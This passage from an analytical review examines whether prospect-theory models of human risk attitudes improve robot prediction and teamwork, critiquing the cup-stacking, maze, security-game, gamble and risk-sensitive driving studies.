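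The evidence has two weaknesses. One player's score was so far from the others that the plot marks it only with an arrow, and a t-test on 17 people can be sensitive to a single extreme value. Both mazes used the same odds, so the test shows that the fitted model carries over to new rewards, but not whether it carries over to new probabilities.

Players took risks at one fork and avoided them at another:

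| Fork | Safe road | Risky road | Players' choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small chance of a large gain | 2 points for certain | 25 points with a 5% chance, otherwise nothing (1.25 on average) | 12 of 17 took the risky road |
| Small chance of a large loss | 0.9 points, or 1 with a 5% chance (0.905 on average) | 1.6 points, or a loss of 8.4 with a 5% chance (1.10 on average) | 15 of 17 took the safe road |

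At both forks, most players chose the road that was worth less on average. Caution can explain only the second choice, and a taste for gambling can explain only the first. Prospect theory predicts both, because people who give too much weight to a 5 per cent chance are drawn to an unlikely prize and put off by an unlikely penalty.

This does not depend on special parameter values. The 1992 medians favour the risky road at the first fork. If the second fork is treated as a single choice, the same medians and the rescaled weights give the safe road a value of about 0.9 and the risky road about −0.5. But in the tower task, the medians predicted the wrong tower. The mazes are therefore better evidence than the towers for the theory behind the risk-aware model.

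Even so, the cautious result is the clearer of the two, as in the other studies. If all 17 players had tossed coins, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 5 would occur about one time in seven, so the noisy-rational model at θ = 0 could account for the first fork. A split at least as uneven as 15 to 2 would occur only about twice in a thousand.

### Stated limitations and later work

Kwon and colleagues name three limitations. The first is the risk of overfitting. They point out that both models learned from the same amount of data in all their studies, but the more flexible model still has an advantage on the choices used to fit it. Second, the robot needs to know the rewards and probabilities. They leave finding actions that still help when this information is missing or wrong to future work. Third, the driving and cup-stacking studies involved a single decision with an immediate result.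 The mazes only partly address this because they were a longer task but had no robot partner.

They also distinguish a risk-aware robot from a cautious one. The risk-aware robot predicts whether its partner will avoid risk, and would plan for the unstable tower if the model predicted that the person would choose it. The laboratory study could not show this flexibility because it offered the same rewards and odds throughout.

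Later researchers have applied the approach to other robot tasks, so far on a small scale. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, studied social navigation, where a robot moves among people and collisions are rare but serious. They compared prospect theory with expected utility as ways to learn a person's rewards from choices between pairs of outcomes. The expected-utility version is the noisy-rational model for pairs. In preliminary experiments on preferences generated by risk-sensitive users, the prospect-theory version recovered rewards with much lower regret, meaning that a robot acting on them would lose less. This kind of experiment measures how much worse the learned rewards are when a robot wrongly assumes that people follow expected utility, but not how many people depart from it.

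Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, studied people in direct contact with a robot. Ten participants held a handle that the robot either pushed towards a target or shoved to the left. A screen showed the probability of a shove, from 10 to 90 per cent. Before each movement, participants chose either to relax or to press to the right in advance, which took effort but protected them from missing the target. To make that effort matter, the researchers set the shove at 80 per cent of the maximum force each person could hold for three seconds.

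One group of participants pressed more often as a shove became more likely, while the other group pressed almost regardless of the odds. Lin and colleagues interpret the second pattern as strong risk aversion, and argue that robots need a model, such as prospect theory, that can vary from person to person. They fitted two models to each participant's choices: a prospect-theory model and a logistic regression, which is a standard statistical model for yes-or-no choices. In this task, the regression has the same form as a noisy-rational model with a penalty for effort.

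Their set-up also allows a simpler explanation of the second group. They give a successful movement a value of 1 and a failed one −1, so pressing in advance gains 2 points whenever a shove comes. At a 10 per cent chance of a shove, pressing gains 0.2 points on average. Anyone who would make the effort for 0.2 points should press at every probability in the experiment, even if they judge the odds perfectly.

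## How much of that gain is due to prospect theory itself?

The risk-aware model has five more parameters than the noisy-rational model, and it can predict that people will choose the worse of two options more than half the time. It can also account for ordinary caution, which economists could explain long before prospect theory. Any of these differences could have produced the better predictions and faster cup stacking that Kwon and colleagues report, even if people do not distort probabilities as prospect theory claims.

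### Six parameters against one

In the tower survey, each model had to match a single number, the 84 per cent of participants who chose the stable tower. Almost any model that can assign the worse option a probability above 50 per cent would have matched it. Even a noisy-rational model with a negative θ (−1.66) predicts 84 per cent. A close match is therefore weak evidence about why people chose the stable tower.

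The risk-aware model's log divergence of −8.7 also overstates how well it would predict other people, because it mainly shows how closely the model matched the group it was fitted to. Suppose a model matched the exact share in one group of 50 and was then used to predict the share in another group from the same population. By chance alone, the two shares would typically differ by about six percentage points. The average divergence would be about 0.02, which has a logarithm of about −3.9.

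The ranking would probably hold for a second group, which is a better defence than the equal amounts of data. The noisy-rational model would still predict at most 50 per cent for the stable tower and would again score about −1.3 if most people chose it. There would still be a gap without overfitting, although overfitting makes it look larger than it is.

The held-out maze is a more direct test for overfitting. A model with too many parameters should predict poorly when fitted to only one game per player, but the risk-aware model predicted play in the second maze better.

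Estimating extra parameters can make a robot's decisions worse when a simpler model already describes the user. In simulations by Tung and colleagues where the user followed expected utility, the robot that assumed expected utility made better decisions in new scenes than the one that also had to estimate CPT parameters.

### What the significance tests counted

For the tower survey, Kwon and colleagues report t(29) = −13.1. They probably ran this test on the 30 sampled sets of parameters, because a paired test on the 50 participants would have 49 degrees of freedom. The article does not state this, but the researchers pooled all the answers into one share before scoring the models, so no participant had a separate score. The reported scores (−8.7 ± 3.0 and −1.3 ± 0.01) also give a t-value of about 13 with 30 observations, but about 17 with 50.

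The driving survey's t(239) implies 240 observations, which could be either 30 people or 30 parameter sets for each of eight versions of the question.

If the inference is right, all 30 parameter sets came from the same 50 answers. The test (p < .001) therefore shows that the risk-aware model fits those answers better across the sampled sets, but not that another 50 people would answer in the same way. The researchers also chose the number of sets, and with 3,000 instead of 30, the t-value would have been about −131 without any more participants.

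Under the noisy-rational model, each person in the tower survey has at most a 50 per cent chance of choosing the stable tower, so the chance that 42 or more out of 50 would choose it is at most about 6 in 10 million. The reported test was probably the wrong one, but the survey still rules out noise around expected points as the explanation for these choices.

The driving results are less secure. In the workshop version of their paper, Kwon and colleagues report that 57 per cent of drivers (17 of 30) stopped in each of two of the eight versions of the driving task. If every driver tossed a coin, a majority at least that large would occur in about three groups in ten. The largest majority was the 80 per cent who stopped in another version, which would happen by chance less than once in a thousand.

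The laboratory results for time and distance do not have this problem, because their nine degrees of freedom match the ten participants.

### One point between the towers

The towers differ by only one point on average, so a noisy-rational model with θ = 0.1 gives the unstable tower a 52.5 per cent chance of being chosen. The model fitted to the survey also gave a probability close to 50 per cent.

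Yet Kwon and colleagues report that their noisy-rational baseline predicted people would build the unstable tower, and in the laboratory the arm reached for the cup that would start it. They don't report the arm's θ. At θ = 5, the model gives the unstable tower a probability of 99.3 per cent, which is close to assuming that people never make mistakes. The experiment may therefore have tested near-perfect rationality instead of noisy rationality.

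This might not have changed what the arm did. Suppose that a clash causes a ten-second delay and that reaching for the closer cup, which starts the unstable tower, saves two seconds. An arm that minimises the expected delay should reach for the closer cup unless the probability of the stable tower is above 60 per cent. The noisy-rational model cannot put that probability above 50 per cent at any θ of zero or more, so its arm would always reach for the closer cup. An arm that predicts the stable tower with 84 per cent probability would reach for the other one. If so, the baseline was fair, and the clashes came from the noisy-rational model's 50 per cent limit.

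The defence is weaker if the arm can wait. Suppose that after three seconds it could see which cup the person wanted and avoid it. At θ = 0, waiting has an expected delay of four seconds (three for the wait, plus an even chance of losing two more by reaching for the farther cup), compared with five for reaching for the closer cup at once, so the arm should wait. At θ = 5, the expected delay of reaching for the closer cup at once is less than a tenth of a second, so the arm should do that. If 84 per cent of people build the stable tower, the arm with θ = 5 loses 8.4 seconds on average, the waiting arm 4.7 and the risk-aware arm 3.6. With these invented figures, the risk-aware arm is still the fastest, but its lead shrinks from 4.8 seconds to 1.1 when θ is low enough for the noisy-rational arm to wait. A study that gave the noisy-rational arm a fitted θ and the option to wait would be a harder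 test for the risk-aware model.

The near-tie also makes it doubtful that the participants were making mistakes. A participant who disliked a collapse as much as losing 1.25 points would find the two towers equally good, and anyone who disliked it more would be right to build the stable one.

People in the driving survey rarely chose the worse option when it was much worse, so a robot needs the risk-aware model mostly for choices where the worse option is only slightly worse. These choices can still matter to the team. A person who gives up one point on average may delay the team by several seconds if the robot arm reaches for the same cup.

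### Plain risk aversion

Ordinary expected utility theory can explain a preference for the stable tower without prospect theory. It keeps the true probabilities but allows a concave utility function, in which each extra point adds less utility than the last, and this is enough to produce risk aversion. If utility is the square root of points, the stable tower has an expected utility of √20 ≈ 4.47 and the unstable one 0.2 × √105 ≈ 2.05, so a person with this utility function prefers the stable tower.

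Much less curvature would be enough to make the stable tower the better choice. If utility is points raised to the power α, any α below about 0.97 does this, because the two towers' expected points are almost equal.

The standard CPT parameters predict a preference for the unstable tower, so the fitted ones must have been different. Kwon and colleagues do not report the fitted parameters for the cup-stacking task, and the parameters cannot be worked out from the choices alone. Each set of parameters in this table predicts that 84 per cent of people will build the stable tower. The last column applies the same parameters to a different gamble, a 5 per cent chance of 420 points, which is also worth 21 points on average.

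| What is distorted | α | γ | θ | 20 sure points over a 20% chance of 105 | 20 sure points over a 5% chance of 420 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards only (square root) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.68 | 84% | 91% |
| Probabilities only | 1 | 0.3 | 0.33 | 84% | Less than 0.1% |
| Both | 0.67 | 0.68 | 1.03 | 84% | 72% |

The three sets give the same prediction for the towers but very different ones for the rarer prize. Researchers would have to vary the odds to find out which set describes people, and the cup studies kept the odds fixed.

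Curved utility can also explain the drivers' behaviour. If a loss of x dollars feels as bad as x to the power 1.2, a 5 per cent chance of a $500 ticket is as unattractive as a certain loss of about $41. The 1992 CPT parameters give the same figure. At a 95 per cent chance, the curved utility gives $479, close to the average loss of $475. It therefore predicts that drivers will be cautious when red lights are rare and almost neutral when they are common, as Kwon and colleagues found. The 1992 parameters give $416 at a 95 per cent chance, which predicts more willingness to take the risk than they found.

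The risk-aware model excludes this explanation because Kwon and colleagues restrict the exponent for losses to values between 0 and 1. When every outcome is a loss or zero, an exponent in that range cannot produce caution, so the model can produce it only by inflating the 5 per cent chance of a red light. The finding that drivers overestimated this chance may therefore reflect the restriction as much as the drivers.

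Researchers who infer rewards from behaviour have begun to use the simpler approach. In *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, Lazzati and Metelli represent a person's attitude to risk with a utility function learned from that person's actions.

The best evidence for distorted probabilities comes from the mazes, where 12 of 17 players gave up 2 sure points for a 5 per cent chance of 25. Square-root utility values the sure points at 1.41 and the gamble at 0.25, so it favours the safe road even more strongly than expected points do. No concave utility function can make the gamble more attractive, but overweighting a small chance can. However, the split was too close to even to rule out random choice. Loss aversion alone would also predict the players' caution at the other fork, so that caution does not show that they distorted probabilities.

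Prospect theory can explain both the maze gamble and the stable tower with one set of parameters, but only within a limited range. At γ = 0.5, α has to lie between about 0.74 and 0.84. If γ is above about 0.62, no α gives the majority choice in both tasks. The theory's success across the two tasks therefore depends on the fitted values, which Kwon and colleagues do not report. The limited range does not count against the theory, because the tasks involved different people, who need not share the same parameters.

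### The comparison that is missing

To separate the effect of prospect theory from that of caution, researchers need a third model between the two that Kwon and colleagues compared, one that combines noise with a concave utility function but does not distort the probabilities. The table shows whether each model can predict what most participants chose.

| Model | Parameters | Stable tower | Stopping when red lights are rare | 5% chance of 25 points over 2 sure points |
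|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise alone | 1 | No | No | No |
| Noise and concave utility | 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Noise and full CPT | 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Comparing the first model with the second would show how much a robot gains by allowing for caution. Comparing the second with full CPT would show how much the other parts of CPT add, mainly distorted probabilities and the separate treatment of losses. The researchers would have to fit all three models to choices at some odds and test their predictions at others, because the cup-stacking odds alone cannot separate the second model from full CPT. They could then have participants work with an arm built on each model. In the cup-stacking task, an arm using the second model would have made the same opening move as the risk-aware arm, so it would probably have saved as much time.

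Later simulations have not filled this gap. Tung and colleagues compared full CPT with an expected-utility model with linear utility, which makes no allowance for caution. Smith and Zhang (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind*, found that an agent that adapts to its partner's attitude to risk coordinates better than one that assumes a rational partner. That comparison does not show what the agent gains over one that models people as noisy or merely cautious.

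### Ten participants and no replication

Even if prospect theory accounted for all of the risk-aware arm's advantage, the size of that advantage would be uncertain. A study with ten participants has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average difference only if it is about as large as one standard deviation of the individual differences. Smaller effects reach significance mostly when chance inflates them, so significant results from small studies tend to overestimate the effect.

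Six of the ten participants had already worked with the Fetch arm. General skill with the arm cancels out in a within-subjects comparison, but experienced users may be better at avoiding a clash or recovering from one. If so, newcomers would save more time, though four newcomers are too few to tell.

The participants' choice of tower could also have affected the times, because the unstable tower was more efficient to build. Kwon and colleagues do not say how many of the five unstable towers participants built with each version of the robot. If participants built more of them with one version, part of the difference in time would come from the tower rather than the arm's predictions.

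The cup-stacking study appears to have no published replication or direct critique. The closest work is a pilot by Lin and colleagues, in which ten people braced against possible shoves from a robot. The pilot did not test whether a robot performs better with a prospect-theory model, but its logistic regression gave curves much like those of the prospect-theory model. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show prospect theory to be the best model for this kind of work and call for experiments in which the models make different predictions.

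They also report that the fitted probability distortions changed considerably when they started the fitting procedure from different values. Three participants behaved almost identically but had very different fitted distortions. According to the regression, all three braced in about 7 to 11 per cent of movements when a shove was least likely and in about 84 to 88 per cent when it was most likely. Their fitted prospect-theory parameters turn a 10 per cent chance of a shove into a weight of 1 per cent for one, 5 per cent for another and 33 per cent for the third. Differences in the fitted penalty for effort and the amount of noise offset these differences in weight, so the distortions are poor evidence of how each person sees the odds.

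Psychologists have raised a similar objection to prospect theory in general. Springer Nature Communities' *The Limited Value of Replicating Classic Patterns of Prospect Theory* argues that many theories predict much the same choices, so repeating the classic results gives prospect theory no special support. It also cites experiments in which most people's choices contradicted the theory. Another team replicated several of these experiments in 2020. Several theories likewise predict that people will choose a safe tower over a risky one.

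## Does prospect theory beat noise in larger experiments?

The largest tests of noisy-rational choice and prospect theory involve no robots. In some, people play against software that guards targets, and in others they choose between gambles on a screen. These tests are still useful to robot designers because they test the same models on thousands of choices and vary the rewards and odds, which the cup-stacking study did not.

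### Guarding eight gates

In a security game, a defender has too few guards to cover every target, so it places them at random, with a chosen probability for each target. The attacker knows these probabilities but not where the guards are on a given day, and picks one target. Like the robot arm, the defender has to commit before it sees what the person does.

Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues developed defenders based on prospect theory and on quantal response, the game theorists' name for noisy-rational choice, in *Improving Resource Allocation Strategy Against Human Adversaries in Security Games* (2011). Their extended study, *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (2013), has the fullest results. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk played the attacker in an online game with eight gates and three guards, modelled on the eight terminals of Los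 Angeles airport. For each gate, the screen showed the reward for getting in, the penalty for getting caught and the probability of meeting a guard.

The researchers fitted the models to 35 games played by 80 people. New players then faced ten defenders under each of seven sets of payoffs, for a total of 70 games, and at least 80 people played each one.

Unlike the risk-aware robot, the prospect-theory defender assumed that attackers chose without noise and always opened the gate with the highest perceived value. A more tolerant version allowed for any gate whose perceived value was within 2.5 of the highest, and defended against the one that would hurt the defender most.

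The noisy-rational defenders won. They earned more than both strict prospect-theory defenders under all seven sets of payoffs. Their lead was significant in all seven against the textbook parameters (counting p-values up to .1) and in six against the fitted ones. The tolerant version with textbook parameters did better, losing significantly in only four. Yang and colleagues published the guard probabilities and the players' choices, from which the average earnings per attack can be calculated. These are the results for three of the seven sets:

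| Defender's model of the attacker | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | −1.59 | −0.15 | −0.67 |
| Prospect theory, textbook parameters | −0.76 | −0.85 | −0.83 |
| Prospect theory, fitted parameters | −1.05 | −0.21 | −1.01 |
| Tolerant prospect theory, textbook | −0.20 | −0.16 | −0.37 |
| Tolerant prospect theory, fitted | −0.29 | 0.80 | −0.29 |
| Noisy-rational, θ = 0.55 | 0.12 | 1.37 | 0.09 |
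| Noisy-rational, θ = 0.76 | 0.21 | 1.27 | 0.05 |

Much of this gap arises because the prospect theory model had no noise. In the 70 games, only 29 per cent of choices fell on the gate that prospect theory predicted, so a defender that prepared for that gate alone was usually wrong. The gate with the highest expected reward drew only slightly more, at 33 per cent. The noisy-rational defenders earned more because they also prepared for the two-thirds of choices that fell on other gates.

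The experiment is therefore good evidence that a defender needs noise in its model. It is weak evidence against the risk-aware model, because that model combines risk awareness with noise and Yang and colleagues did not test the two together.

### What noise alone misses

The published choices allow a rough test of the missing combination, prospect theory plus noise. Under the first set of payoffs, the defender that assumed perfect rationality spread its guards so that every gate was worth about 1.65 points on average to the attacker. With θ at 0.55, the noisy-rational model predicts that 12 or 13 per cent of players will open each gate. The 86 players did not choose so evenly. The table compares their choices with the predictions of prospect theory plus noise, using the textbook parameters from the study and θ = 1.

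| Gate | Reward | Penalty | Chance of a guard | Prospect theory with noise | Players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −7 | 49% | 3% | 17% |
| 2 | 8 | −4 | 53% | 9% | 6% |
| 3 | 3 | −6 | 15% | 11% | 7% |
| 4 | 7 | −8 | 36% | 3% | 1% |
| 5 | 6 | −4 | 44% | 10% | 5% |
| 6 | 7 | −2 | 59% | 24% | 23% |
| 7 | 8 | −9 | 37% | 2% | 5% |
| 8 | 2 | −3 | 7% | 38% | 36% |

Apart from gate 1, the match is close for a model that was not fitted to these choices. But the same calculation fails for the second set of payoffs, where the perfect-rationality defender again made all the gates about equally good. Two of them had no guard and gave a guaranteed 1 point. Prospect theory with noise predicts that 71 per cent of players will open one of these two gates, but only 34 per cent did. An even split across the eight gates would have been a better prediction.

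Neither theory can explain how players chose between those two gates. Both gates offered the same guaranteed point, and neither would have a guard to impose a penalty, but the screen still listed a penalty of 3 for the first and 10 for the second. Of the 90 players, 24 opened the first gate and 7 opened the second.

A simpler rule does predict this preference. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, kept the noise but replaced expected reward with a weighted sum:

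value = −9.85 × (chance of a guard) + 0.37 × (reward) + 0.15 × (penalty)

Penalties are negative numbers, so a larger one lowers the value. Since the rule adds the penalty instead of multiplying it by its probability, a penalty lowers the value even when it cannot happen. The rule predicts that 2.9 times as many people will open the first unguarded gate as the second, close to the observed ratio of 3.4, but it overestimates how many people will open each gate.

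Nguyen and colleagues estimated the three weights from 33 people playing ten games and tested the rule on 100 other sets of payoffs. Its predictions passed a goodness-of-fit test for 51 of them, compared with 8 for the noisy-rational model. This comparison somewhat favours the new rule, because its weights came from the same earlier experiment as the test games, while the noisy-rational model's θ came from a different one.

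The rule also helped the defender, although the evidence against plain noise is indirect. Nguyen and colleagues compared it with MATCH, a method that limits the defender's losses when the attacker errs, without predicting the attacker's choice. MATCH had beaten the noisy-rational defender in an earlier study with more than 100 sets of payoffs.

| Players and game | Weighted sum significantly better | No significant difference | MATCH significantly better |
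|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 gates | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Security experts, 8 gates | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 gates, old weights | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 gates, new weights | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The experts were current or former members of an Israeli intelligence unit. Their choices followed expected reward slightly more closely than the online workers' did (θ of 0.91 versus 0.77), and the defender's advantage over MATCH was smaller. With 24 gates, the advantage grew after the researchers re-estimated the weights from people playing that game. A robot's designer should probably expect similar changes when moving a model to a different task or group of users.

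Yang and colleagues made a smaller addition to the noisy-rational model, an extra attraction to the least guarded gate. In a second experiment, the defender with this addition did significantly better under two of four sets of payoffs. In those two, the defender would lose at least 6 points if the least guarded gate was broken into, and more than a tenth of players opened that gate when a plain noisy-rational defender had left it exposed. In the other two, the defender would lose only 1 point from a break-in there, and the addition made no significant difference.

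### Adding probability weights to the noise

Later security games did combine noise with probability weighting. In *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games*, Abbasi, Short and colleagues (2015) had 167 people collect stars from six metro stations while avoiding two officers. The researchers fitted their models to 70 per cent of the data and tested them on the rest. The root-mean-square error in the predicted share of moves was 0.187 for the noisy-rational model, 0.170 for the best version of the weighted sum and 0.164 for the best model with probability weighting. The model with probability weighting was significantly better than the noisy-rational model (p = .005), but not significantly better than the weighted sum without probability weighting (p = .43).

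The fitted weights also did not have the shape that prospect theory predicts. Players underweighted chances below about 13 per cent of meeting an officer and overweighted larger ones. They also cared more about gains than about losses of the same size. The risk-aware model's limit on γ rules out the first pattern.

*A Game of Thrones* (Kar, Fang and colleagues, 2015) found the same reversed curve in a game where players set snares for hippos in a park of 25 cells, nine of them guarded. Each group played five rounds over several weeks. Without probability weighting, the fitted weight on rangers in the weighted sum was positive, implying that poachers wanted to meet them. With probability weighting, it was negative, as expected.

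Imai and colleagues link a reversed curve to trial-and-error learning. Such learning may not explain these results, because the players saw the odds on the screen and the curve already had this shape in the first round of the poaching game.

Even with a more plausible probability-weighting curve, the defender could still do badly. On one map, the defender that combined the weighted sum with probability weighting averaged −5.26 in the second round, when it first used what it had learned. A strategy that only guarded against the worst case averaged −0.18. After a successful attack, 75 per cent of players chose a similar cell in the next round, compared with 52 per cent after a failure. The best defender also modelled this tendency. It averaged −0.10 in the second round and beat the other models across all the rounds. For repeated play, modelling recent success was therefore more useful than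 modelling distorted probabilities.

### Nearly 10,000 pairs of gambles

In security games, a crowded screen and an opponent can affect people's choices along with their attitudes to risk. Peterson and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, removed the opponent and asked people to choose between gambles, using almost 10,000 different pairs. They let neural networks learn the curves that each theory allows, rather than adopting Tversky and Kahneman's formulas. An expected-utility network could learn any utility function but had to use the true probabilities, while a prospect-theory network could also learn a probability weighting function. They then scored the networks on held-out pairs.

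Prospect theory predicted these choices better than expected utility. With plenty of training data, less restricted networks did even better, particularly those in which the value of one gamble could depend on the other gamble in the pair. With little data, they lost this advantage because they had to learn regularities that are built into prospect theory. Prospect theory is therefore most useful to designers who have few observations, as most robot laboratories do. Its advantage over expected utility also supports the idea that people distort probabilities. But that advantage is an average over thousands of gambles, so it doesn't guarantee better predictions in any particular task.

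### Is it risk or arithmetic?

Prospect theory's better predictions may arise because people find gambles hard to evaluate, rather than because they feel differently about risk. *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) tested this by asking participants to value ordinary lotteries, such as a 10 per cent chance of $25, and "mirrors" that keep the arithmetic but remove the risk. The mirror of this lottery pays 10 per cent of $25, or $2.50, for certain. Anyone who understands the offer should value it at $2.50, whatever they think about risk.

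Participants valued the mirrors much as they valued the lotteries. Oprea found apparent probability weighting and loss aversion for mirrors, even though they involved no probabilities and nobody could lose. The people who showed these patterns most strongly for mirrors also tended to show them for lotteries. He concluded that much of the behaviour that prospect theory describes comes from the difficulty of the calculation.

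Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) argue in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment* that the similarity between lotteries and mirrors is a product of the experiment. They attribute it to the three-quarters of participants who made at least one mistake on the comprehension questions. Someone who mistook the mirror for a lottery would naturally give both the same value. The participants who made mistakes also often put a higher value on a plainly worse option, at 5 to 10 times the rate in earlier studies.

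In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea answered that the result disappears only if one both drops these participants and uses the median. Among those who made no mistakes, the mean valuation of the mirrors still showed the pattern. He regards the median as a poor summary of such uneven data.

Both sides' numbers can be correct, because random answers can shift the average without changing the median. Suppose that four in five people value the $2.50 mirror correctly and the rest pick amounts at random between $0 and $25. The median is $2.50, but the average is $4.50, as if people had treated 10 per cent as 18 per cent. For a mirror worth $22.50, the average would be $20.50, as if they had treated 90 per cent as 82 per cent. Nobody in this example distorts a probability, but the random answers pull the average towards the middle of the scale because there is more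 room for error on one side of the correct value than on the other.

The example shows why average valuations are a poor basis for deciding whether a person's errors are random or systematic. It doesn't settle the dispute, since some people may misjudge mirrors in a more systematic way. Even if they do, that wouldn't prove that attitudes to risk play no part in how people value lotteries, because the same behaviour can have more than one cause.

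### Noise before the choice

The noisy-rational model adds noise at the last step, after the person has worked out what each option is worth. *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2021) adds it at the first step, when the person perceives the amounts of money. Each amount is perceived with a random error proportional to its size. Because these perceptions are unreliable, the person shifts their estimates towards the amounts they usually encounter. They then choose the option with the higher expected reward, with no aversion to risk.

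The result nevertheless looks like risk aversion. Let ν be the size of the error and σ the spread of the usual amounts, both measured on a logarithmic scale. The person's estimates then respond to the true amounts with a strength of

β = σ² / (σ² + ν²),

which is below 1 whenever there is any error. (This β is not the exponent for losses in prospect theory.) When a person chooses between a sure amount C and a chance p of winning X, the probability of taking the gamble is

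P(gamble) = Φ( [ln(X/C) − ln(1/p)/β] / (√2 ν) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If β were 1, the person would be indifferent when the prize was 1/p times the sure amount, which is also where the expected rewards are equal. Since β is below 1, the prize has to be larger than that. In the tower task, p is 20 per cent, so the prize would have to be 5 times the sure amount at β = 1 and about 7.5 times at β = 0.8. The actual ratio is 105/20 = 5.25.

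With σ set at 0.5, the model gives these predictions for the two towers:

| Error in perceiving the points (ν) | β | People who build the stable tower |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.99 | 32% |
| 0.10 | 0.96 | 54% |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 84% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 99% |

An error of σ = 0.25 reproduces the 84 per cent in the tower survey, which the noisy-rational model cannot do. This value is invented, so the match is not evidence that people misperceived the points, particularly since the survey gave the rewards as plain numbers. But it does show that random error alone can produce a large, consistent majority for the worse option.

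This version of the model cannot explain why some maze players gave up 2 sure points for a 5 per cent chance of 25, because it always predicts caution about gains. Noise in how people perceive probabilities could explain this choice. If a person's estimate moves a tenth of the way from 5 per cent towards 50 per cent, the chance seems to be 9.5 per cent and the gamble seems worth 2.4 points.

In *Note on When are Decisions Improvable*, Enke and Graeber use the term "cognitive uncertainty" for people's doubt about which decision is best for them, given their own preferences. This doubt can come from unclear preferences or from difficulty combining the parts of a problem, so a person may be unsure about a gamble even when the screen states the payoffs and odds exactly.

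For a robot that faces the same people in the same task, the cause of their choices may not matter, because noisy perception, prospect theory and a concave utility function can all predict a preference for the stable tower. Their predictions differ when conditions change. If people have less time to look at the rewards, a designer using the noisy-rational model would lower θ and predict a more even split, whereas the early-noise model predicts a larger majority for the stable tower if haste makes perception less accurate. A clearer display should bring people closer to the choice with the higher expected reward if they are misperceiving the amounts, but would do little to change a real dislike of risk.

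## Does it help a robot to learn its partner's attitude to risk?

The risk-aware arm in the cup-stacking study planned for the stable tower with every partner. That would have suited the 84 per cent of people in the tower survey who preferred the stable tower, but not the other 16 per cent. A robot that learned each partner's attitude to risk might work well with both groups.

The survey cannot show how much such a robot would gain, because learning about a partner helps only if people differ from each other consistently, and each person chose only once. If 84 per cent of people always build the stable tower and the rest never do, a robot that learned its partner's preference from the first tower would avoid every later clash, while a robot with a single fixed model would keep clashing with the same 16 per cent. If instead everyone builds the stable tower 84 per cent of the time, there is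 nothing to learn about individuals, and both robots would clash in 16 per cent of trials.

### Following an erratic driver

The best evidence comes from a driving game in which a participant follows an erratic driver's car as closely as possible without hitting it. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models* (Majumdar, Singh and colleagues, 2017) tested this with ten people using a joystick. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) then used a realistic simulator with a steering wheel and pedals, again with ten people.

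Both studies modeled the driver with coherent risk measures, which come from finance, rather than with prospect theory. In these models, the driver considers a range of probabilities for what the leading car will do, and judges each plan by how badly it would turn out on average under the worst probabilities in that range. The researchers call the range the risk envelope. The driver is risk-neutral if the envelope contains only the true probabilities, and always plans for the worst case if it contains every possible set of probabilities.

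For example, suppose that following closely carries a penalty of 10 if the leader brakes and none otherwise, while hanging back always carries a penalty of 4. If the leader brakes 30 per cent of the time, the average penalty for following closely is 3, so a risk-neutral driver follows closely. A more cautious driver might consider only the worst half of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Braking makes up 60 per cent of that half, so this driver judges the penalty for following closely to be 6 and hangs back.

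Each choice a driver makes narrows down the envelope. In this example, the range of a driver who follows closely cannot include a braking probability above 40 per cent, because that driver would then have hung back. Majumdar and colleagues combined many such restrictions and, in a computer-generated example with three possible outcomes, came close to the true envelope after about 20 choices. However, their method assumes that every choice is optimal, so a single slip could rule out the driver's real range. Singh and colleagues allowed for slips by putting the risk-adjusted costs into the exponential formula of the noisy-rational model.

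For comparison, Singh and colleagues fitted a noisy-rational model that used the same formula with ordinary expected costs, so the two models differed only in how they treated risk. Majumdar and colleagues compared their model with a risk-neutral one, in which the driver minimises expected cost.

In the simulator study, each participant practised for about a minute, then drove for a minute to provide data for fitting and another to test the predictions. Every 1.5 seconds, the leading car randomly carried on, accelerated or braked (30 per cent each) or changed lanes (10 per cent). Participants knew the four manoeuvres but not their probabilities.

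The risk-sensitive model predicted the following distance better for all ten people. Its error was between 2.6 and 22.0 per cent smaller, and 10.6 per cent smaller on average. If the two models were equally good, all ten differences would favour the same one only about once in 500 studies. Singh and colleagues describe three of the drivers in detail:

| Participant | Style of driving | Reduction in distance error | Reduction in speed error |
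|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Stayed about six car lengths behind | 22.0% | 23.1% |
| 5 | Often braked early to keep a safe distance | 13.3% | 14.3% |
| 4 | Stayed about three car lengths behind | 2.6% | −0.3% |

According to the fitted envelopes, participant 2 drove as if the leader would brake 50 to 85 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 30 per cent. Participant 5 gave braking a very low probability but was unsure how often the leader would accelerate. Participant 4's envelope showed little distortion, which is consistent with the two models predicting this person about equally well. A single number for risk aversion could not describe both participants 2 and 5.

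The improvement for participant 2 also came at useful moments. Once, when the cars were close together, the risk-sensitive model assigned a probability of about 89 per cent to the braking that followed. The noisy-rational model spread its prediction over many paths, including some that would have brought the cars even closer. The risk-sensitive model made its worst errors when the cars were five or six lengths apart and a collision was unlikely. Singh and colleagues attribute some of these errors to slight overfitting.

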